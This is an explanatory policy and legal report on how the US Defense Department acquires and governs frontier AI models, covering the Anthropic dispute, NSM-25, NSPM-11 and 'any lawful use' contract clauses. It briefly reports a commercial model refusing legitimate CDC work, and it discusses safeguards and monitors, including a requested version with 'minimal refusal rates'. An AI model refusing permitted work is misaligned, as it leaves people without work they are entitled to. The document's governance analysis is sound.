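# Frontier AI in US defence policy and the law that governs its providers

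## How did the US military come to depend on commercial AI models?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Most are large language models, which are programs that companies train on huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and summarise documents. When connected to other software, such a model can also work as an "agent", carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The US Defense Department (DoD, or the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since a September 2025 executive order) gets its frontier models from a few private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google, xAI and, until the relationship broke down in early 2026, Anthropic. Its staff use them for work ranging from contract paperwork to analysing intelligence and planning operations.

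This is an unusual position for a military. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Elly Rostoum observes that the Pentagon historically either built critical technologies itself or tightly controlled their production, whereas frontier models come from firms with their own shareholders, reach and policies. That account is slightly too simple, since the department has bought ordinary commercial software for decades. But some AI companies want a say in how the military uses their products, which makers of ordinary software do not usually ask for. How much of a say they can keep depends partly on how a model gets onto a military network.

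### From the company to a classified network

The Pentagon assigns its cloud systems an "impact level" based on how sensitive their data is. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, and Level 6 covers secret data. Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Both the supplier and its product need approval. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent 18 months in vetting before a Pentagon agency gave it a Top Secret facility clearance.

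The fullest public account of the next steps comes from the lawsuit Anthropic filed in March 2026 over its exclusion from government work. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or to a prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract and hires subcontractors. Outside cloud providers and the department then run their own security tests and evaluations. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback. The department approves the model for operational use only after these steps. The whole cycle repeats with each new version because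 Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one entirely; it cannot patch a Claude model the way a software firm patches a program.

Once a model is delivered, it stays as it was, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down or see the department's prompts. This mattered in court because Emil Michael, the under secretary who acts as the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had warned in a March 2026 memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic had the technical means to do so, and its lawyers backed away from the theory.

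Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the government as also concerned about undisclosed guardrails that Anthropic might build into its products before delivery. This concern is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's lack of access after delivery doesn't address it. Testing partly does. The court noted that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss hidden biases, though tests can only sample the situations that testers think of. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the concern applies to every company that supplies the Pentagon with such models.

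### Where a company can put its limits

A company can restrict what customers do with a model in three ways. It can train the model to decline certain requests wherever it runs. It can add real-time safeguards, which are separate software that monitors prompts and answers and sometimes blocks them. And it can write a usage policy, which is a set of contract terms that list what customers may not do.

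The commercial version of Claude has all three. They can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals while using the commercial model, and Anthropic had to help resolve them. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, is less restrictive. According to the California district court, it has a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic also wrote a more permissive usage policy for defence customers, which allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions and no direct view of what the department was doing, so it would presumably have learned of a breach only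 if somebody told it.

OpenAI took a different approach. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment that runs only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that OpenAI operates and updates, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. The company argues that this makes its limits more enforceable than a usage policy alone could. That seems right as a matter of engineering, because a supplier that runs the safeguards can act on what they detect. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The papers confirm that OpenAI engineers will work inside the military, including at combatant commands, but the government blacked out the entire section on "System Oversight", so it remains unclear whether the arrangement works in practice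 as OpenAI describes.

The Pentagon has also tried to negotiate how the model itself behaves, asking OpenAI in writing for fewer refusals. Biddle reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that, in one of the released documents, the department requested a version with "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the signed contract contains that language, and OpenAI says it rejected the clause in a draft.

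### How use grew

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners, since March 2025. Few Pentagon employees used generative AI of any kind at that point. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, recalled about 80,000 users at the start of the second Trump administration, many of them on "homebrew, bespoke models" from places such as the Air Force's research laboratory. Michael gave the same figure for December 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2026), so either the number hardly changed during that year or one of the two officials has the date wrong.

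Turning to commercial suppliers became official policy on July 14, 2025, when the Pentagon's central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The office described a "commercial-first approach" to adopting AI. It also listed the military platforms that already had commercial models built in, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and battlefield data (CDAO, 2025).

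The money was perhaps less important than what the companies agreed to do. They would build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Under terms that The Intercept found in all four agreements, they would also advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join its staff in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. The department was starting to rely on its suppliers for judgement as well as software. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that a company has a conflict of interest when it assesses the dangers of its own product. The Pentagon reasoned in the contracts that these firms can foresee advances in the technology and so protect it from a strategic surprise. Both points seem fair.

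Mass use began with GenAI.mil, a website that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to service members, civilian staff and contractors. The site first offered a version of Google's Gemini cleared for Level 5. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told the whole workforce to log in and use AI every working day, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. OpenAI announced in February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, that ChatGPT would be added, but it did not go live until August 31, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. xAI's Grok was added the same day.

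Officials put the number of people who had used the site at 1.3 million in May, 1.5 million in June and 1.7 million in September, out of a workforce of about 3 million. These totals appear to include anyone who logged in once. They also do not fit well with the headline *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published within two days of the 1.7 million figure. Mazol's estimate that half a million people use generative AI "pretty much every day" is a better guide to how much work would stop without it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same September conference that the department lacks the computing capacity to use AI in everything.

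Claude was never added to the site. Negotiations broke down when the Pentagon insisted on an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, and Anthropic would not give up its two prohibitions. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that allows the government to exclude a supplier. The California court struck down that designation in August. In September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge under a different statute, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

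The break-up is also the best evidence of dependence. Anthropic had a supplier's interest in describing Claude as extensively deployed for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but Hegseth's conduct supports that description. In the meeting where he gave the company its deadline, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to compel supply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on production for national defence. When he then cut Anthropic off, he required it to keep serving the department for up to six months. He would probably not have needed either step if the department had a ready substitute. US Central Command reportedly continued to use Claude in the bombing of Iran after the ban.

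The Pentagon responded by looking for more suppliers. On May 1, 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. In the announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department limited the deployments to "lawful operational use" and promised an architecture that avoids locking the military into one vendor. Michael said the same day that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

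The eight companies are not interchangeable replacements for Claude because, as Michael explained, they include developers of proprietary models, suppliers of open models and infrastructure firms such as Microsoft and Amazon. Breaking Defense found that some of them were still finalising terms when the Pentagon announced the agreements, and officials gave no prices or dates. In late September, Mazol was still describing the spread of frontier models to secret and top-secret networks as a plan. In a July letter, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), the Office of Senator Warren complained that the department had told Congress and the public too little about its use of these tools. The agreements make the Pentagon less vulnerable to a dispute with any single company, but its dependence on the industry as a whole has, if anything, grown.

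### Who makes the rules, and who can change them

The table lists the kinds of rules that apply to these arrangements, from highest authority to lowest. They also differ in how easy they are to undo.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Congress and the states, by ratification | Congress and the states, by amendment; courts, by interpretation | The First Amendment's protection of speech |
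| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Congress, by a later statute | Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. 3252), the Pentagon's own power to exclude a source from national security systems |
| Regulation | An agency, using power that Congress gave it, usually after public comment | The agency, usually by the same procedure; Congress, by statute | The defence procurement rules on how to use Section 3252 |
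| Presidential memorandum | The president | The same president or any successor, at once | NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security agencies |
| Department directive | The secretary of defense or a deputy | Any later secretary | Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems |
| Contract | The department and the company | Both together; either may be able to end it on the terms it contains | A usage policy |

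A lower rule has to stay within every rule above it, as the Anthropic case shows. Congress defined a supply-chain risk in statute and required a written finding before any exclusion. A Pentagon regulation also required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The California district court found that his order exceeded what the statute, the regulation and the Constitution allowed.

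Contracts are the lowest layer of rules, but they can be the strictest, because a company may refuse by contract a use that all the higher rules permit. They are also the hardest for outsiders to read, and OpenAI's agreement has blacked-out pages. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth ordered that every DoD contract for AI services include an any-lawful-use clause, so what the department asks of its suppliers now depends on an order that the next secretary can withdraw. OpenAI tried to use its contract to preserve a higher rule. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 by its date of January 2023, and the company maintains that this holds the Pentagon to the present standard even if a later secretary rewrites the directive.

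The 2025 agreements, GenAI.mil and the May 2026 deals all came from decisions by the Pentagon and its suppliers. Such decisions are near the bottom of the table, among the layers that change fastest. Which layer now governs the military's relationship with the companies whose models it uses, and is that layer enough?

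## What rules has each administration set for military AI?

Most of the rules written for AI in national security are memoranda, which a successor can cancel at once. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024, and the White House published a framework of prohibited and high-impact AI uses alongside it. Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon in January 2026. President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. It replaced NSM-25 and is now the highest-ranking AI policy for the military and the intelligence agencies.

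### NSM-25 and its framework

Biden wanted national security agencies to use more AI. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he warned that the country risked losing ground to its competitors unless agencies adopted AI with "responsible speed". He told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to propose simpler buying rules, so that firms without experienced contracting teams could compete and the government could access "a wide range of AI systems". He also required each agency to have a chief AI officer, a governance board and a yearly inventory of its high-impact AI uses.

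The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set the detailed limits. They applied to AI inside national security systems, which are government information systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar purposes. The framework listed nine prohibited uses. Agencies could not use AI to infer a person's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone, to make the final decision on someone's immigration status, or to remove human involvement from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. They could use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing, and only with trained people responsible for the estimates. Some of the other prohibitions added little to existing law, such as the ban on using AI to "unlawfully suppress" free speech, which was already illegal.

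A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger things like safety, privacy or civil liberties. The framework presumed that several activities were high-impact, including classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and using biometrics alone to track people in real time for military action. Before such a use, an agency had to weigh the expected benefits against the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and plan for the risk that they would trust it too much. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

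A chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following the practice would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days, but the public would learn only the number of waivers. The adviser also received the inventories. Autonomous weapons stayed under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Under a footnote, the framework gave outsiders no rights they could enforce in court, so it depended on agencies policing themselves.

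Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to begin following the minimum practices. Biden left office three months before that deadline, so carrying out most of the framework fell to the Trump administration, which later rescinded it.

### Hegseth's January 2026 strategy

NSM-25 was still formally in force when Hegseth set out a very different approach. His AI strategy was one of three coordinated memoranda he issued on January 9, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). It rested on the view that military AI is a race and that the Pentagon had been running it too slowly. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, has likewise argued that the department had historically under-deployed AI and needed to integrate it quickly across the workforce, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of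 Military Power*.

In the strategy, a memorandum from the Department of War (2026) to its senior leaders, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. In AI research the word means that a system reliably pursues the goals its developers and users intend, but in a Pentagon memo it could just as well mean agreement between offices. Either way, he was telling the department to accept more risk to move faster.

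Hegseth ordered the CDAO, the Pentagon's central AI office, to arrange for suppliers' newest models to reach the department within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He gave a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" the authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". Seven flagship projects had to report every month on how fast they were deploying AI. One of them, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth also ordered measures of how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help the mission, and said that future funding would depend mainly on these measures. The unclassified text has no comparable measure of errors or of harm to civilians.

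The 30-day target looks optimistic. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil more than six months after OpenAI's announcement, although it was OpenAI's first product on the site and an update to an approved model might be faster. Thirty days also seems too short for the kind of realistic testing that the Biden framework required for high-impact uses, unless a department tested each new model mainly by comparing it with the last one.

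The waiver board presumably had no power over the Biden framework's rules while NSM-25 stood. Almost everything in the framework was a "non-statutory requirement", and Hegseth made no exception for presidential directives, but a secretary cannot overrule a president. The board could still waive the Pentagon's own rules, which make up much of what governs testing and security approval day to day.

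Under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth redefined the term. He told the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and models whose usage policies might limit lawful military applications. He ordered benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days, and gave the department 180 days, until July 8, to add the any-lawful-use clause to its AI contracts. He also required the CDAO to bring all of the department's existing AI guidance into line. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the office in charge of responsible AI in the older sense had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026.

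### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) extended much of this approach to all national security agencies. In it, Trump accused earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy" and said they had "fostered dangerous dependencies on single vendors". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, NSM-25 also burdened agencies with "ideological mandates", which probably refers to duties such as promoting equity and inclusion in AI governance.

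The complaint about bureaucracy has some merit, since the framework did add assessments, reviews and reports. But while NSM-25 was in force, the Pentagon signed its four big agreements of July 2025, opened GenAI.mil and put more than a million people on it, so the memorandum can't have been much of an obstacle. The complaint about single vendors is weaker, because Biden had asked for a wide range of suppliers and the Pentagon got Claude Gov in March 2025, under Trump. NSM-25 had no rule about a supplier's power to cut off a system in use, and NSPM-11 adds one.

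**Control of fielded systems (clause 2(c)).** Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The government has a strong case for this, because a commander cannot plan an operation around a tool that its maker might withdraw halfway through, and voters can hold a president, but not a company's board, to account for how the military fights.

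The wording is less clear than the aim. In the memorandum, the phrase about knowledge and approval follows only the last item, modification, but the fact sheet applies it to disabling and degrading as well. The difference could matter a good deal to OpenAI, which operates the safety software around its classified deployment. If that software can block a request, OpenAI arguably has a capability to prevent use. The memorandum's text seems to rule that out, while the fact sheet's version would permit it with approval. Claude Gov raises no such problem, because Anthropic has no access to it after delivery. Anthropic therefore seems to fit clause 2(c) better than OpenAI does, although the Pentagon had expelled Anthropic as a supplier and kept OpenAI.

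**Ending contracts (3(b)).** Agency heads must terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2 of the memorandum. This duty also covers the companies' work as subcontractors. An agency can grant itself a waiver of up to one year if it needs the company, for instance for an urgent operation or testing, but its head must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists the termination duty among the tasks due within 90 days, but the clause has no deadline, so it presumably applied at once.

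Trump did not define a "pattern of conduct" or provide for a hearing. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) identifies the clause as a key point for contractors, and the law firm expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements. The phrase "any lawful use" does not appear in NSPM-11. To treat a company's insistence on a usage policy as a "pattern of conduct", an official would have to argue that a contractual prohibition is a "capability to prevent use", or that negotiating over one obstructs the policy of supplying frontier models "without delay". Both arguments seem strained, but a company that wants to keep its government business may not want to test them. This is the companies' main worry about the clause, because a supplier that can neither see nor stop a use has little to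 rely on except its contract.

Clause 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts that they could previously choose to keep, but it gives them no new power to do so, since they must act within existing law. An agency now needs a waiver to keep a supplier, whereas under the Biden framework it needed one to skip a safeguard.

**Civil liberties (2(d)).** National security agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that agencies get almost no instruction on how to comply. It also points out that the clause refers to the privacy of "American citizens", while constitutional and privacy protections extend to many noncitizens. A memorandum cannot shrink those rights, and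 Trump told agencies to follow applicable law, but the phrase could still lead officials to write internal guidance that protects fewer people than the law does. EPIC's first objection is more serious, because a ban on unlawful surveillance does not specify what is lawful.

**New guidance (3(c) and 3(d)).** Trump gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems (an interagency group that sets security standards) 90 days to issue a new policy for AI in national security systems. A classified annex was due the same day. The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as is appropriate. Those rules, which the budget office issued in April 2025, kept a category of high-impact AI with minimum safeguards, so a policy that follows them closely could restore a fair amount of the Biden framework.

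Under clause 7(c), NSPM-11 creates no enforceable rights, so nobody can sue the government for breaking it. The Biden framework had a nearly identical disclaimer, so the change of administration took no legal claim away from anyone. A company that loses a contract under clause 3(b) would have to sue on other grounds, such as the contract, a statute or the Constitution.

Two former officials, Michael Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, were less alarmed than EPIC in their assessment of the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change. That seems right about buying from several vendors and about human responsibility within the chain of command, but much less so about the framework of prohibited uses, which Horowitz does not discuss.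 Horowitz's larger doubt is whether anyone will trust this White House to apply its own language on accountability. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks that clause 2(c) settles who controls a deployed system, but that nobody has settled whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. Nguyen wants Congress to decide. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a warmer response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomes the updated policies and the plans to hire technical staff.

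On June 2, Trump had signed a separate executive order on access to frontier models. The White House says the order is meant to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. Trump did not cite it in NSPM-11, and it seems to affect the military's own use of AI only indirectly.

### What has appeared since June

The 90-day deadlines fell on September 3, 2026. As of early December there appears to be no public report that the government has issued the governance policy, the classified annex or the update to Directive 3000.09 that Trump ordered in clause 3(a). The government could have issued the annex secretly, and the policy too if officials classified it, although the Biden framework was public.

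Other tasks were due on October 3, including faster procurement and standard methods for testing AI. White House officials review the testing methods before publication, so agencies may have met that deadline without publishing anything.

The clearest visible step is a different memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM-12*. In it, Trump set out the structure of the Committee on National Security Systems, which has to help write the missing policy. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* describes new deadlines of 30 to 120 days for work on incident reporting, cloud security and inventories of systems. These cybersecurity rules do not replace the limits on what agencies may do with AI.

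EPIC's complaint that NSPM-11 has no framework for protecting rights was slightly unfair in June, when Trump had just ordered a new policy. The complaint is more persuasive now, three months after the deadline for that policy.

### What one signature removed

Clause 3(f) of NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This removed the safeguards that existed only in those Biden administration documents. Others remain because they are also required by a statute, the Constitution or a separate Pentagon directive.

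| Safeguard in the 2024 framework | Position after June 5, 2026 | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on inferring emotions, or religion and politics from biometrics alone | Gone | General privacy and anti-discrimination law |
| Ban on AI making final immigration decisions | Gone | Ordinary immigration law |
| Testing and trained oversight for AI casualty estimates | Gone as a specific rule | The law of armed conflict, which requires precautions but has no test for AI |
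| Human in the loop for nuclear decisions | Presidential ban gone | A statement of policy by Congress in the defence act for fiscal 2025 |
| Risk assessment and monitoring for high-impact uses | Gone, unless the new policy restores them | A general duty to test in clause 2(c) |
| Yearly inventories and public waiver counts | Gone | No equivalent in NSPM-11 |
| Privacy and civil liberties officers | Survive | 42 U.S.C. 2000ee-1 |
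| Bans on unlawful discrimination and suppression of speech | Survive in substance | The Constitution and civil rights statutes |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Survive, with an update due | Directive 3000.09 |

Some of the surviving safeguards are weaker than they appear. The privacy officers keep their posts and their duty to report, but they are no longer instructed to include AI waivers in those reports. The duty to test has also changed. The 2024 White House framework required agencies to look for harm to people, including privacy violations and differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Clause 2(c) lists security, reliability, availability and whether systems work together. A model could pass all of those tests and still flag innocent people as threats more often in one ethnic group than in another.

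It is also unclear which documents count as "associated guidance". NSM-25 had required each department to write its own rules for AI in national security systems, and some of those rules may repeat the framework's limits. If they count, they lapsed on June 5. But in clause 3(e) Trump told agency heads to revise their existing policies after the new guidance comes out, which suggests that the old departmental rules stay in force until then. On that reading, the delay in issuing the new policy is keeping parts of the Biden framework in force at the agencies that adopted them.

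## What do contracts with AI companies control?

The government's new policy on AI in national security systems is overdue, so for now many of the limits written specifically for frontier AI are in the Pentagon's agreements to buy models. How effective those limits are depends partly on the legal form of the purchase, which determines whose terms apply and where a company can take a complaint.

### How the Pentagon buys a model

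An other transaction agreement is a defence agreement, mostly for prototypes, that is exempt from many procurement rules. Congress authorised these agreements for research in 10 U.S.C. 4021 and for prototypes in 10 U.S.C. 4022. The prototype statute favours companies that do little traditional defence work, which include most AI developers. It also lets the Pentagon move to full production without a new competition if it chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeded. Anthropic's July 2025 deal was a two-year prototype agreement of this kind, according to Jessica Tillipman's Lawfare article *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, notes that press reports suggest other recent AI deals took the same form.

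In an other transaction, the two sides write the licence themselves, and the company's usual terms apply only if the agreement includes them. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, does not apply, and neither do its default clauses on payment, disputes and termination. The Contract Disputes Act, which gives contractors a fixed route for claims against the government, does not apply either. The parties can choose to copy these protections into their agreement, and a well-advised company probably would.

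The Pentagon can also buy a model under the FAR as a commercial product or service, in which case the contract starts from the company's standard licence. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four trade associations filed on Anthropic's side in the Washington appeal, traces the government's preference for commercial buying to a 1994 statute. Under 41 U.S.C. 3307, agencies are supposed to add only the clauses that a law or executive order requires, or that fit standard commercial practice. An any-lawful-use clause is hard to justify under this rule, because Hegseth ordered it in a departmental memorandum, which is neither a law nor an executive order, and AI companies routinely restrict what their commercial customers may do. But the department doesn't have to accept a licence that fails to meet its needs, and can negotiate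 different terms or buy from another company.

Many procurement statutes also don't apply to commercial purchases. Most of these protect the government, for example by giving it rights to a supplier's cost data. The company keeps its rights under the Contract Disputes Act, and the standard commercial clause has long required both sides to agree to any change in terms. Parts of this framework are unsettled. DoD (2026) now sets its rules on patents, data and copyrights through a "class deviation", a departure from the published regulation that lasts until the department rescinds it or writes it into the rules. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports that the Trump administration has also proposed new FAR rules on terminations and bid protests.

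A model can also reach the military inside another company's product. Claude reached classified networks partly through Palantir's Maven system. The developer licenses its model to the prime contractor, and the developer's usage policy restricts the Pentagon only if the contractor has passed the restriction on. The developer normally has no contract with the government for that work, so it cannot bring its own claim under the Contract Disputes Act and has to persuade the contractor to bring one. Anthropic had a direct agreement and a Palantir deployment at the same time, and its rights under the two may well have differed.

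OpenAI has not said what type of agreement its classified deal is. Tillipman considers this a serious gap, because nobody can tell whether a "red line" is enforceable without knowing the agreement's type.

### "Any lawful use", word by word

The Pentagon appears never to have published the standard any-lawful-use clause that Hegseth ordered in January. At the time, LexBlog described the language as "not yet publicly released". The public has to rely on the versions that companies, reporters and other agencies have released. The department does publish model terms for AI in other cases. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes an October 20 memo with adaptable contract templates on "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality.

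The word "any" replaces a supplier's list of forbidden uses with a single test of lawfulness. OpenAI's published version permits "all lawful purposes", provided they are consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The department sets its own operational requirements and most of its own protocols, so the last two conditions limit it less than they seem to.

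When a contract limits the government to lawful uses, Tillipman argues, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment" of what is lawful, because it acts on its own reading and the contractor can object only afterwards. In *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a former CIA lawyer goes further, arguing that a use that is only arguably illegal does not breach such a contract. The lawyer contends that very little in national security is clearly illegal, because courts have decided so few cases. One example is a fleet of autonomous drones placed around the world with orders to attack a country's leader whenever the system judges that this would serve American interests. The lawyer thinks this should be illegal but that the department would have a respectable argument that it isn't.

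The claim about breach seems slightly overstated. A judge who reached the question would have to decide whether the use was lawful, and could rule against the government even though its argument was plausible. But a company deciding whether to object has to do so without that ruling, weighing its own lawyers' opinion against the Pentagon's, often about classified facts.

Lawful "use" and lawful "purpose" also differ slightly. Catching foreign spies is a lawful purpose even when a particular search is unlawful, so a clause that mentions only purposes might not cover the method. OpenAI's version avoids this problem by also requiring consistency with applicable law. The Pentagon must obey the law with or without such a clause, so the clause adds little restriction beyond a possible contract claim. It also gives the department no new legal power. In practice, it removes whatever limits the company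 would have added.

The clause also does not specify which date's law applies. "Any lawful use" most naturally means any use that is lawful when it occurs, so if Congress repeals a restriction, the contract permits more uses without being amended. OpenAI says its own agreement is different because it refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today".

The published text supports this only in part. The one dated reference, to Directive 3000.09, is in a sentence about testing. A separate, undated sentence prohibits OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A secretary who loosened the policy on human control could plausibly argue that the contractual limit had loosened with it, even though the 2023 testing standard still applied. The surveillance paragraph does not clearly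 freeze the law either. It names the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but the year is part of the statute's name, and Congress has amended the act many times since. The parts of the agreement that OpenAI has not published may freeze these laws more clearly.

### What each company has agreed to

Anthropic's two retained restrictions flatly prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, regardless of what the law allowed. This was why Anthropic wanted them and why the Pentagon objected. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, who concluded that no private company should hold "the rules and the policies of the United States military". This is a strong argument on democratic principle, especially since a company can change its usage policy overnight.

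OpenAI describes its red lines in similar terms and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. The contract is weaker. OpenAI's red line rules out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", but the contract prohibits this only where some other authority already requires human control. OpenAI relies on engineering to prevent the uses that the contract leaves open. The deployment is cloud-only, and the company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. That is probably true of a weapon that has to work without a data link, but the argument is less convincing for a connected weapon, or for software that picks targets in a data centre and passes them on.

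The surveillance terms improved after a public backlash. On March 2, OpenAI announced new wording that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". It also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. Tillipman finds weaknesses in the wording. The prohibition opens with "consistent with applicable laws", so it might cover only surveillance that is already illegal. The word "intentionally" could also allow the system to turn up information about Americans as a by-product of a broader task.

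A second added sentence partly answers the first of these objections. In it, the department accepts that the limit prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The parties would hardly have needed to spell this out if it only repeated existing law (the next section covers what surveillance law allows). But the word "deliberate" does not cover tracking that occurs as a by-product, and the former CIA lawyer points out that "U.S. persons and nationals" leaves out undocumented immigrants and temporary visitors.

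Google's terms are known only from press reports, which go back to a story in The Information. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the parties agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers who want a binding prohibition write "shall not", so "should not" may be no more than a statement of intent. The phrase about oversight may also apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case mass surveillance would be acceptable with appropriate oversight and control. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that the deal covers "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. According to Tom's Hardware,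 Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards.

OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but this evidence suggests that Google either was not offered them or did not accept them. Google could still decline work without needing a contract term, and it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

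xAI has published nothing comparable. Fortune (2026) reports that it accepted similar "any lawful purpose" language, as did Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, and that only Anthropic refused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in March that one competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. This was a rival's prediction, and xAI's actual terms may be stricter.

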